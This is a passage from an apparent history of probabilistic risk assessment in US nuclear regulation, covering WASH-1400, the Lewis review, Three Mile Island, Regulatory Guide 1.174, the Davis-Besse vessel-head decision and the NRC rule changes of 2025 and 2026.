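Analysts had often left out such causes and calculated that whole systems would fail only once in 100 million or a billion demands. Rasmussen's team examined 22 systems at Surry and estimated that about three quarters would fail between once in ten demands and once in 10,000. In the system that injects emergency water at low pressure, human error accounted for 60 per cent of the estimated failures and faulty hardware for 16 per cent. The team's estimates were close to the actual failure records where it had them.

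To estimate harm to the public, the team analyzed 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data. It did not quantify the risk of sabotage because it could find no convincing way to estimate the chance of an attack on a plant.

### The results

WASH-1400 estimated the probability of a core melt at about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one in 20,000. This is roughly the average of its estimates for the pressurised-water reactor (6 × 10⁻⁵) and the boiling-water reactor (3 × 10⁻⁵). It gave an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 3,300. For 100 reactors, the central estimate implies a one-in-200 chance of a core melt each year.

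As a check, the team pointed out that commercial and military reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, and concluded that the true figure was below one in 1,000. The check is weak, because even if the upper bound were the true figure, the chance of seeing no core melts in 2,000 reactor-years would be about 55 per cent. The record was long enough to rule out very dangerous reactors, but not to distinguish one in 20,000 from one in 5,000.

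The study was more informative about which accidents mattered. The large pipe break, which had shaped the design of emergency cooling, contributed only about 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth as much as the dominant accidents. At Surry, small breaks and cooling failures after a loss of outside power were important sources of risk. These cooling failures included station blackout, in which the emergency generators also fail. At Peach Bottom, the main dangers were failing to shut the reactor down quickly and failing to remove decay heat afterwards. Human error and maintenance were important in roughly half the systems the team analysed.

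This ranking is more reliable than the total. If the analysts had underestimated every accident's probability by a factor of ten, the total would be ten times too low, but the ranking would not change. It would be wrong only if they had misjudged some probabilities much more than others, which could happen if common causes affected one type of accident and not another.

The team also concluded that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant. The most likely outcome was less than one death and less than $1 million in property damage. The team estimated a one in 100 million chance per reactor-year of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people soon afterwards. Such an accident would need a large release, bad weather and many people downwind at the same time.

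The Executive Summary used these figures to compare reactors with other hazards. It stated that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor strike on an American population centre, and that non-nuclear accidents and disasters were about 10,000 times more likely to cause large numbers of deaths. The charts behind these comparisons counted only early deaths. A later table showed that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance might also cause 170 cancers a year for a few decades, or several thousand in all. The summary also compared estimates for an event that had never happened in a commercial plant with frequencies of plane crashes and fires drawn from long records.

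WASH-1400 estimated the risk but did not claim that it was acceptable or set a criterion for accepting it. The report stated that a broader segment of society should decide whether the risk was acceptable, although its summary encouraged readers to draw a conclusion.

### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall complained to the NRC in 1977 that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC responded by asking seven experts, including both critics and defenders of the study, to review it under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group published its findings in September 1978, six months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

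Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, supported the method. They argued that event trees and fault trees are a way of organising logic, so it makes no sense to call them fundamentally flawed. The difficulty is in filling them in. The trees also simplify the world, since a real valve can leak rather than be fully open or shut, and a fire can range from trivial to disastrous.

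The group could not tell whether the estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ was too high or too low, but was certain that WASH-1400 had understated the uncertainty by allowing for an error of only about a factor of five in either direction. It did not propose a replacement for that factor. Lewis made the same distinction on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, saying that the group had no reason to think that Rasmussen had overstated or understated the risk itself.

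The reviewers' clearest example concerned common-cause failures. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail to go in. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail with a probability of 10⁻¹². For an upper bound, the team assumed that in 1 per cent of the cases where one rod fails, all three do, which gives 10⁻⁶. It then multiplied the two bounds and took the square root:

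√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

This step had no engineering justification. An ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times higher. The lower bound was absurdly low, and it pulled the answer down by a factor of 1,000. The reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". The NRC's staff had made a better estimate of shutdown failures from operating experience, using the one known case in 659 reactor-years. Their estimate was four or five times higher than the figure in WASH-1400, so the error was moderate even though the argument was very poor.

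Extending the results from two reactors to 100 added uncertainty that the study had not estimated. Peach Bottom, for example, had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated risk from one type of shutdown failure by a factor of ten. Many other reactors lacked one. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to risk as the study claimed.

Other errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The team had often used regulators' cautious assumptions, and it gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had done during the fire at Browns Ferry. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the estimates were most likely too high by a factor of 12 and that the error ranges were too small by a factor of 13. The company had worked on WASH-1400, so its support for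 the central estimate carries less weight than its agreement that the ranges were too narrow.

The group did not object to expert judgement in itself. It compared the practice to betting on horses, where the odds set by experienced people agree remarkably well with the results over many races. Rasmussen's team had asked experts about individual steps, such as the failure of a particular component, rather than having them guess the probability of a core melt. Most of the experts were familiar with the kind of event they were asked about. The group advised more caution where experts had no experience, as with the rupture of a reactor vessel.

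They disagreed about how much the trees might have left out. No analysis can include every sequence, so an analyst has to show that the missing ones add little. Some members thought undiscovered sequences might raise the total by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had established.

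Lewis and colleagues criticized the presentation more harshly. They found the report so hard to follow that outsiders could not review it properly, and they called the Executive Summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". Lewis later told the commissioners that the summary read as a public statement that reactors were safe.

They also thought the NRC was neglecting the best parts of the study. WASH-1400 had identified small breaks and human errors as important, but the agency's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. The study had already proved useful at least once. It had traced much of the risk in pressurised-water reactors to a problem with a type of valve, which the affected plants had dealt with by 1978. They could do this without knowing whether the overall risk was one in 20,000 or one in 5,000.

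### What the NRC withdrew

In October 1975 the NRC called WASH-1400 "a soundly based and impressive work". On 18 January 1979 it issued a policy statement withdrawing "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1979). The NRC also said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable, and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate.

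It did not withdraw the rest of the report. The same statement supported wider use of PRA in regulation, and told staff to use parts of WASH-1400 where the data were good enough. The instructions to staff drew the line in some detail:

- Staff could use the study's estimates to compare designs or requirements with one another, if they took account of the Lewis group's criticisms, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.
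- They could rank accident sequences by importance where a shortage of data did not undermine the comparison.
- They could not state an absolute failure probability for part of a plant without adequate data, and then only if they could quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious estimate.
- They could compare reactors with other risks only if they also indicated how uncertain the reactor figures were.

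These rules separated using a risk calculation to compare reactor designs from using it to compare reactors with other hazards. An analyst comparing two pump layouts can often use the same doubtful failure rates for both, so some of the error cancels out. The error does not cancel this way when the analyst compares reactors with hurricanes.

The *New York Times* gave the public a simpler message with its headline, "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study". Tom Murley, who had helped Rasmussen and later ran the reactor regulation office at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), said that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff", as quoted in *The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's short online history by Wellock.

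### What the study foresaw of Three Mile Island

The accident came ten weeks later, when the pumps for the secondary cooling system at Three Mile Island's Unit 2 failed. An unauthorised maintenance procedure kept the backup pumps from working. Pressure rose until the relief valve opened and stuck open, and misleading instrument readings led the operators to cut back the emergency water. Later, as steam formed in the system, the main coolant pumps began to vibrate and the operators stopped them too.

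WASH-1400 had identified this class of accident, a small loss of coolant, and had ranked it above the large pipe break. It had also warned that human error and maintenance could disable safety systems. Its conclusion that a damaged core need not cause a disaster outside the plant was broadly right about Three Mile Island, where the molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel.

WASH-1400 did not predict the sequence of events at Three Mile Island. As Bartel notes, its analysis of Surry had no path in which operators turned off pumps they needed because they had misread the state of the plant. This was partly because the team had never studied a plant like Three Mile Island. Both plants are pressurised-water reactors, but different companies built them and their steam generators differ, so accident sequences at one do not apply directly to the other.

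The omission also reflects how analysts build event trees. In the example of the leak and two pumps, the tree stops once a pump starts, because the core then has enough water. At Three Mile Island, the emergency water was available, but the operators reduced it. To include that, an analyst would have to add a branch in which the operators believe there is too much water and estimate how often they would believe it. That frequency depends on their training and on what the control panel shows. The human errors that WASH-1400 describes are mostly simpler, such as failing to open a valve or miscalibrating a sensor, and are easier to treat like component failures.

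If the NRC had followed the study's ranking, it would therefore have put more effort into small leaks and the operators who had to manage them. Somebody might then have noticed that they could mistake a leaking reactor for an overfull one. The ranking would not have identified specific faults, however, and nothing in the study's fault trees for Surry pointed to the valve indicator at Three Mile Island.

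Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis group, said in 2015 that, in retrospect, WASH-1400 had not missed any important accident sequences. This is true if "small loss of coolant with operator error" counts as one sequence, but not if a sequence must include the operators' actual mistakes. A broad category is enough for setting research priorities, while someone writing an emergency procedure needs the details.

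The Three Mile Island accident restored interest in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), although one accident could not show whether WASH-1400's estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ was right. Official inquiries called for more use of PRA. Levine, by then head of research at the NRC, had begun planning studies to fill the gaps in WASH-1400, and most of them started soon after the accident. They included work on earthquakes at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and on fires and human error at Sandia National Laboratories. By 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, considered PRA important for reviewing licences, judging new designs and deciding what to inspect.

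## Risk-informed regulation: how probabilities enter a decision without settling it

After Three Mile Island, the NRC trusted its method of estimating accident risk for some purposes but not for others. It still had to decide what an official should do with an estimate such as "one core-damage accident in 25,000 years". For more than a decade it decided case by case. In the 1990s it adopted a general policy that estimated risk can influence a decision but should not be the only basis for it.

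### Risk-informed and risk-based decisions

The NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), attached to Vietti-Cook's memorandum, calls a decision *risk-based* if it rests solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment, and *risk-informed* if officials consider those results together with other factors, such as engineering analysis, defence in depth, safety margins and the plant's record.

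Suppose an owner wants to remove a backup pump and calculates that the core damage frequency (CDF) would rise by one in ten million a year. Under a risk-based rule that allowed increases of up to one in a million a year, the owner could remove the pump. A risk-informed regulator would also ask whether the plant could still cope with a single failure, and whether the remaining pump might fail for a reason missing from the calculation.

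The commissioners declined to endorse risk-based regulation because it would rely on risk assessments more heavily than the uncertainties in those assessments allowed. They specifically named completeness, an uncertainty that critics of WASH-1400 had raised in the 1970s. They made an exception for narrower questions, so a company may still use a probabilistic calculation to show that it meets a particular criterion, such as a limit on radiation dose.

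The white paper places risk-informed decisions anywhere between purely deterministic and risk-based, depending on the issue. An official who briefly consults a risk estimate and one who gives it nearly all the weight can therefore both call their decisions risk-informed.

### The safety goals

An estimate of risk is of little use to a regulator who has nothing to compare it with. WASH-1400 had deliberately left the question of acceptable risk to others. The NRC answered it in August 1986 with a policy statement on safety goals, which limits the risk that a reactor should add to the risks people already face:

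- For people living near a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- Their risk of dying from a cancer that the plant causes should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying from cancer for all other reasons.

Suppose that each year 5 people in 10,000 die in accidents and 20 in 10,000 die of cancer. The goals would then allow an added yearly risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for early death and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for fatal cancer.

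A plant owner cannot easily check these figures, because doing so means estimating how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people would leave in time. The NRC therefore uses two substitutes, given in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the current version of its Regulatory Guide 1.174. A CDF of 10⁻⁴ a year stands in for the cancer goal, and a *large early release frequency* of 10⁻⁵ a year for the early-death goal. In a large early release, radioactive material escapes rapidly from the containment before evacuation and other emergency measures take effect.

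The substitutes work only if an accident is not too deadly. With the illustrative figures above, a plant with one large early release in 100,000 years meets the early-death goal if the release kills no more than one in 20 of its neighbours:

10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

By the same reasoning, a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁴ meets the cancer goal if a core-damage accident causes fatal cancer in no more than one in 50 neighbours. The NRC defined these figures for water-cooled reactors. A core whose fuel is already liquid cannot melt in the same sense, so the reactor's designer would need a different measure.

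The safety goals are stricter than the legal minimum. The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public regardless of cost, and it describes the working figures as a prudent margin above that level. Under the working figures, WASH-1400's central estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ was acceptable, but its upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ was not. A regulator using the goals therefore has to consider the width of the uncertainty as well as the central estimate.

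### From station blackout to a general policy

In 1988 the NRC adopted a rule on station blackout, a danger that WASH-1400 had ranked highly and that the design-basis analysis left out. The rule, section 50.63 of the regulations, requires a plant to keep its core cool and its containment working through a blackout of a specified length. The length depends on how many emergency power sources the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the plant is likely to lose outside power, and how long the grid would probably take to recover.

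A plant with unreliable generators in a region of frequent storms must therefore last longer than one with better equipment and a steadier grid. Likelihood determines how many hours the plant must last, but the test is still deterministic. The plant either can or cannot last that long, and checking this doesn't require knowing its total CDF.

Before its August 1995 policy statement, the NRC used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) piecemeal, "as deemed necessary or useful", according to *The evolution of the U.S. nuclear regulatory process* (2018). The statement committed the agency to using PRA more in all regulatory matters. By the NRC's account, methods and data had to be good enough to support each use, and PRA had to complement the deterministic approach and defence in depth. Existing rules would stay in force until the agency formally changed them.

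The statement also called for estimates that were as realistic as practicable, with supporting data open to public review. The call for realism departed from design-basis analysis, which uses pessimistic assumptions. Those assumptions are misleading for judging which of two accidents contributes more to risk, because the analyst may have been more pessimistic about one than the other.

The NRC said that staff could use PRA both to remove unnecessary conservatism and to support new requirements. But plant owners have a financial incentive to look for rules they can drop rather than rules they should add. New requirements for existing plants also have to pass the agency's "backfit" procedure, which controls when it can impose them. In later guidance, the NRC tried to correct this imbalance by asking owners to look for areas that need stricter requirements as well as looser ones.

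### Regulatory Guide 1.174

The NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998 to put the policy into practice. It applies when an owner wants to change a plant's *licensing basis*, the rules and commitments under which the plant operates. The guide is not a regulation, and owners may propose another method. It sets out five principles:

1. The change complies with current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
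2. The plant keeps its defence in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the safety goals.
5. The owner monitors the effects of the change.

Only the fourth principle depends directly on a risk estimate. To apply it, the owner calculates how much the change would increase the core damage frequency and the large early release frequency, then checks which of three regions the results fall in.

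| Region | Increase in CDF per year | Increase in large early release frequency per year | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | The NRC considers the change, usually without asking for the plant's total |
| II | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | The NRC considers it only if the total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and the total release frequency is below 10⁻⁵ |
| I | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | The NRC does not normally consider it |

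The change has to satisfy both sets of limits. A modification that weakened the containment might make a large release much more likely without changing the CDF, so checking the CDF alone would miss the problem.

The NRC describes the boundaries as "indicative values only" and deliberately blurs them, because PRA models are too approximate for an estimate of 9 × 10⁻⁶ to differ meaningfully from one of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reviewers examine a request more closely as its estimate approaches a boundary. Some programmes let owners approve certain changes themselves, but under these programmes owners must treat the limits as firm and go to the NRC if an estimate exceeds them.

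The limits are meant for assessments that include fires, earthquakes, floods and periods when the reactor is shut down. Many plants' assessments omit some of these, and the owner must then show that the missing risks would not affect the decision. The NRC also demands a better PRA when a request relies more on its results, and it has endorsed technical standards for judging a PRA's quality.

### Two requests from one plant

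Suppose a plant has a CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Its owner wants to test the emergency pumps every six months instead of every three, so a fault could go unnoticed for longer. Using a PRA, the owner estimates that the change would raise the CDF by 3 × 10⁻⁶.

The increase falls in Region II, so the total matters:

4 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.3 × 10⁻⁵ = 4.3 × 10⁻⁵

This is below 10⁻⁴. Suppose one core-damage accident in ten leads to a large early release. The release frequency would rise by 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁶, which also meets the limits. If the containment were weaker and one accident in three led to such a release, the total would be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and the request would fail, even though the increase in core-damage frequency was the same.

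The owner has now satisfied one principle out of five. If a regulation specifies quarterly tests, the owner also needs an exemption. The NRC will want to know whether a fault common to all the pumps could go undetected for longer, since that would undermine the redundancy on which defence in depth relies. The pumps must still deliver enough water to meet the plant's safety analysis with a margin. Finally, the owner needs a plan to track pump failures and to act if they become more common than assumed in the PRA.

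The owner might offer to compensate for the change with new procedures, such as having workers connect a temporary pump by hand. The NRC accepts some such procedures but prefers permanent equipment, and the owner would have to show that the plant was not relying too much on procedures.

A year later the same owner proposes a different change, which would add 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the original CDF. The total would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵, still below 10⁻⁴. The NRC would not normally consider the request, because the increase is twice the upper limit of Region II. Strong evidence on margins and defence in depth would not ordinarily make up for an increase that large.

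A low risk estimate is therefore necessary but not sufficient for approval, while a high one is usually enough for refusal. The NRC acknowledges that it could have let safer plants increase their risk up to the safety goals. It chose to allow only small increases because the estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept emerging, even in a mature industry.

The owner could combine the second change with an improvement. If a new backup power supply cut the CDF by 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, the net increase would be 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is in Region II. The NRC accepts combined requests but considers more than the net figure, so the owner has to quantify each part separately. The parts should generally be related, and together they must not make an already important accident more likely. The owner also may not accept more risk from fairly common events in exchange for less risk from rare ones, such as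 earthquakes.

Splitting a large change into small ones should not work either, because the guide calls for considering the cumulative effect. Ten changes of 9 × 10⁻⁷ would each fall in Region III but would together add 9 × 10⁻⁶.

### The decision to let Davis-Besse keep running

In 2001 the NRC used the guide to decide whether to shut down a reactor, a purpose it had not been written for. Cracks had been found at the Oconee plant in South Carolina in the nozzles, the tubes that carry the control-rod mechanisms through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the pressure could eject the nozzle, and cooling water would escape through a hole a few inches wide.

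The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. There was good reason to expect a leak, because all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress.

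Davis-Besse's operating conditions prohibited any leak of this kind, so a deterministic criterion already covered the problem. But the NRC believed it needed firm proof of a leak to enforce the criterion, and nobody could get it without shutting the reactor down. The NRC's staff instead drafted an order on the grounds that the plant might be hazardous, and used Regulatory Guide 1.174 as the nearest available guidance.

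In mid-September the staff concluded that the plant met only the first of the five principles. Existing inspections could not reveal the state of the nozzles, so the staff could not confirm defence in depth, safety margins or adequate monitoring. The risk estimate was close to an unacceptable level and highly uncertain.

At the end of November, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, to lower the operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F, and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted the offer and dropped the order. One NRC official regarded the measures as "window dressing". The agency later learned that this operator would also have had other duties.

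#### The 2001 estimate

The staff multiplied two numbers. They estimated that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of coolant about once in 50 years, and took from FirstEnergy a probability of 1 in 370 that such an accident would damage the core:

(2 × 10⁻²) × (2.7 × 10⁻³) = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year

They estimated the added probability of core damage for the seven weeks from 31 December to 16 February at about 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 200,000. This treats seven weeks as a tenth of a year, when the true fraction is nearer 0.13. Using 0.13 would give about 7 × 10⁻⁶, but the difference is small compared with the other errors.

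#### The hole in the vessel head

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in February as agreed. On 7 March 2002 it found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Cooling water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle. The acid had corroded through the full thickness of the steel head, about six inches, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge and crack.

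The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added probability of core damage at 6 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 170. This figure is not directly comparable with the one from 2001 because it covers a full year and includes two other faults discovered after the shutdown. Debris could have blocked the sump from which the emergency pumps recirculate water, and could also have damaged the high-pressure pumps.

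| Estimate | Faults included | Period | Added probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Nozzle failure | Seven weeks | About 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2001, over a full year | Nozzle failure | One year | About 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2005, vessel head only | Nozzle failure and corrosion | One year | Above 10⁻⁴ |
| 2005, all faults | Nozzle failure, corrosion, sump and pumps | One year | 6 × 10⁻³ |

On a yearly basis, the final figure is about 110 times the one from 2001. The faults were much more dangerous together because a hole in the vessel head makes a leak likely and a blocked sump makes the leak hard to survive.

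The staff's mistake was to leave out an accident in which the corroded head itself burst. They had not underestimated nozzle ejection, the accident they did analyse. The 2005 analysis put its frequency at 10⁻² a year, half the figure they had used. With the bursting of the head included, the 2005 analysis estimated that the plant would lose coolant through a break of some size about once in five years of operation in that condition. That estimate relied on expert judgement about how the cavity had grown, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the omission clearly mattered more than any error in the staff's multiplication.

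#### GAO's criticism and the NRC's reply

GAO's consultants argued that the NRC should have considered corrosion. A 1987 industry study had found that leaking boric acid could eat away up to four inches of steel a year, and French regulators already took the danger seriously. The NRC had acknowledged the possibility in a 1994 memorandum but decided it was not urgent because the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head. The crack had probably been leaking for six to eight years when FirstEnergy found the cavity.

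The consultants also objected that the staff had not estimated the uncertainty in the result, which the consultants thought was large enough to make its value questionable. GAO could not establish how much the number had influenced the decision. Some officials said they had relied on it, and another said he had ignored it. The NRC did not record its reasoning at the time and sent FirstEnergy an explanation only a year later.

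The NRC (2004) replied that it depended on owners for accurate information. It had understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the vessel head, and at the six similar plants the leaks had left only small, dry deposits and no corrosion. It added that the same damage would have been there if the plant had shut down in December. This is true and shows that the delay did not cause the damage, but it does not show that seven more weeks of operation were safe.

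The two agencies also disagreed about which number to compare with the guide. GAO used the yearly rate of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is well inside Region I. The NRC multiplied that rate by the fraction of the year in question and obtained an average of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, in Region II. It argued that otherwise running for seven weeks would count as no safer than running for a year. GAO's consultants compared this averaging to excusing someone who drives at 100 miles an hour a tenth of the time because the car's average speed is only 10.

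The NRC was right that a shorter exposure carries less total risk, but its averaging method gives no reason to spread the seven weeks over one year rather than ten, which would make the result ten times smaller. Regulatory Guide 1.174 deals with changes to a plant's licence, and its limits do not settle how to treat a short period of unusual danger. The probability of core damage during the period is the clearer measure. A separate NRC guide on relaxing a plant's technical specifications suggested a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for that probability, and the Davis-Besse figure was ten times higher. GAO accepted this guide did not directly apply either, although an NRC official had cited it to defend the decision. NRC officials also said the agency had sometimes tolerated much higher temporary risks elsewhere.

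Defence in depth and safety margins are supposed to protect against whatever a risk estimate misses. At Davis-Besse, the assessment of both relied on the same mistaken beliefs about the plant as the risk estimate. The NRC's written explanation justified the decision partly on the grounds that all three barriers against a release were intact, when one of them had a hole almost all the way through it. The staff had first concluded that they could not confirm that most of the principles were met without a better inspection, and this was the sounder judgment. The guide did not specify what should happen when a plant failed several principles, and managers could set the staff's conclusion aside without explaining why.

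GAO recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions. The NRC refused, arguing that its rules covered the vast majority of cases and that senior managers should weigh the unusual ones. It considered the combination of deterministic and probabilistic factors a strength. Combining them lets officials respond to unusual facts but makes their decisions harder to check than a calculated fuel temperature.

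### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, the agency proposed eight rules with comment periods in July and August 2026 alone and had nearly finished the proposal stage. Most of the changes were therefore still proposals late in the year.

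| Rule | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Final | An alternative licensing system for reactors of any type |
| Part 57 (May 2026) | Proposed | Licensing of microreactors and others with similar risks |
| July 2026 rule | Proposed | Design-basis events, emergency cooling, oversight and siting |
| September 2026 rule | Proposed | Earthquake design, staffing, reporting and new requirements for existing plants |
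| October 2026 rule | Final | Designs that the energy or war departments have already authorised |

**Part 53** was under development before the order. While the NRC was still writing it, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) said it would be risk-informed, open to any reactor technology and "performance-based", meaning that the rules specify the result a plant must achieve and leave more of the method to the designer. Although Part 53 is the NRC's most explicitly risk-informed system, it keeps a deterministic category of design-basis accidents, with separate design criteria for other events.

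Under the July proposal, applicants could still sort initiating events into its frequency categories without a full PRA. An owner that chose the optional analysis of large pipe breaks would have to show that the NRC's general transition break size suited its own plant. The NRC has drafted a guide for this, *Plant-Specific Applicability of the Transition Break Size*.

*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the September proposal, docket NRC-2025-1138, would apply "a more risk-informed, graded approach" to earthquake design. The proposal would also change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants. That procedure affects whether risk estimates lead to stricter rules as readily as to looser ones.

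Whether an owner needs a PRA depends on the type of licence and the owner's plans. The traditional licensing rules do not require a full one, and an owner who never asks for a risk-informed change can largely avoid Regulatory Guide 1.174. An owner with a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, must have a PRA by the time fuel is first loaded, keep it up to date, and currently upgrade it every four years. A marked-up NRC draft of Regulatory Guide 1.200 describes a different schedule, with upgrades due within five years of the first fuel loading or of the NRC's endorsement of a new standard.

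The October rule is final but narrow. It lets an applicant for a commercial licence rely on an earlier authorisation of the same design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense). The executive order called for the NRC to review only new risks in such cases, not those the other department had addressed. According to the NRC, applicants under the rule must show how the earlier authorisation satisfies NRC regulations and address any differences in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions.

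Time in service could be one of the most important differences. A demonstration reactor that runs for a year can show that its pumps and control systems work, but it cannot reveal a leak that takes six years to corrode through a vessel head.

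## When probabilities became credible in nuclear safety, and where they did not

In 1979 the NRC rejected WASH-1400's estimate of total risk but kept using other parts of the study. Whether a probability deserves trust depends on its intended use and on how much evidence supports the part of the calculation relevant to that use.

### Three uses of a risk estimate

An engineer can use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to rank a plant's weaknesses, to compare the plant before and after a change, or to show that its total risk is below a limit. An error that invalidates one of these uses may not affect another.

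Suppose an assessment gives a core damage frequency (CDF) of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year from leaks and another 2 × 10⁻⁵ from earthquakes. The plant's owner wants to test the emergency pumps less often, which would raise the figure for leaks to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. Nobody knows that the earthquake figure is ten times too low.

| Use | Result with the mistaken figure | Result with the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking weaknesses | Leaks and earthquakes matter equally | Earthquakes matter about ten times as much |
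| Comparing before and after | The change adds 3 × 10⁻⁶ | The change adds 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Meeting a limit of 10⁻⁴ | Total of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the plant passes | Total of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, so the plant fails |

The comparison still holds because the earthquake figure is in both totals and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a set of NRC staff answers to common questions, gives this as a reason to trust a change in CDF more than the CDF itself. This fails if the plant would need the same pumps after an earthquake, because the error would then affect the difference too. The ranking can still correctly show which leaks to deal with first, even though it is wrong about earthquakes.

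The third use, the most demanding, was the one people wanted first, from the Hanford reviewers of 1950 to the sponsors of WASH-1400. But regulators first found PRA useful for smaller questions. Bartel reports that Saul Levine, who ran the study, used it in 1975 to check the existing regulations, and found some too strict and others inadequate. By the late 1970s, according to Siu and colleagues, NRC staff were using probabilistic analysis to study the reliability of backup batteries and other direct-current supplies, and to compare containment designs. In the early 1980s they considered it when plant owners asked to keep equipment out of service for longer.

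Ranking and comparison therefore gained acceptance at about the same time, and the 1979 policy statement allowed both. Judgements about total risk came later, but not last. In 1985 the commissioners used the owners' risk assessments when they allowed the Indian Point reactors to keep running, a year before the safety goals and 13 years before Regulatory Guide 1.174 set general limits for changes. The proposed order better describes how much weight the NRC gives each use than when each one began. Even now, the NRC does not approve a change on the basis of a low total risk alone.

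### A list of scenarios that grew

Confidence in PRA depends partly on whether later events reveal types of accident that the analysts missed. WASH-1400's main categories have held up well, but the study covered reactors running at full power and mostly dealt with failures that begin inside the plant's systems.

Later analysts filled many of the gaps. WASH-1400 analyzed the Browns Ferry fire only cursorily, and detailed fire models first appeared in industry-funded assessments of the Zion and Indian Point plants. In 1990 a French study found that a reactor could, under some conditions, have a similar core damage frequency when shut down as at full power. The fuel still needs cooling during a shutdown, but workers may have taken backup equipment apart for maintenance. The NRC responded by commissioning studies of two American plants.

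Small leaks remained important after these discoveries, so much of the early ranking survived. The discoveries affected the early totals more, because every missing scenario makes a total too low. Agreement between an early total and a later one can hide such omissions. WASH-1400 implied about 5 × 10⁻³ core-damage accidents a year for 100 American reactors, and Siu and colleagues obtained roughly the same figure for the fleet four decades later. They call the similarity largely coincidental. The newer figure includes earthquakes, fires and floods, for which WASH-1400 gave no comparable estimates, and the plants had also changed. Studies from the mid-1990s had given about 10⁻², and the later fall reflects both safer plants and different modelling.

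### Failure data and the precursor programme

Engineers can test a pump far more thoroughly than a whole reactor. If a pump starts 300 times in a row, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 100 attempts. They can collect that many starts quickly from a fleet of reactors with several pumps each. According to Siu and colleagues, components, unlike whole plants, are similar enough for engineers to pool their records across plants.

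The NRC used these records to check the failure rates in earlier assessments and found general agreement. It also compared predictions for five types of safety system with operating experience. The predictions were reasonably consistent with experience for four types, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Some early estimates of how often accidents begin, which were based on expert judgement, turned out to be too high. These comparisons are evidence for PRA, but only for the parts of an accident that happen often enough to be counted.

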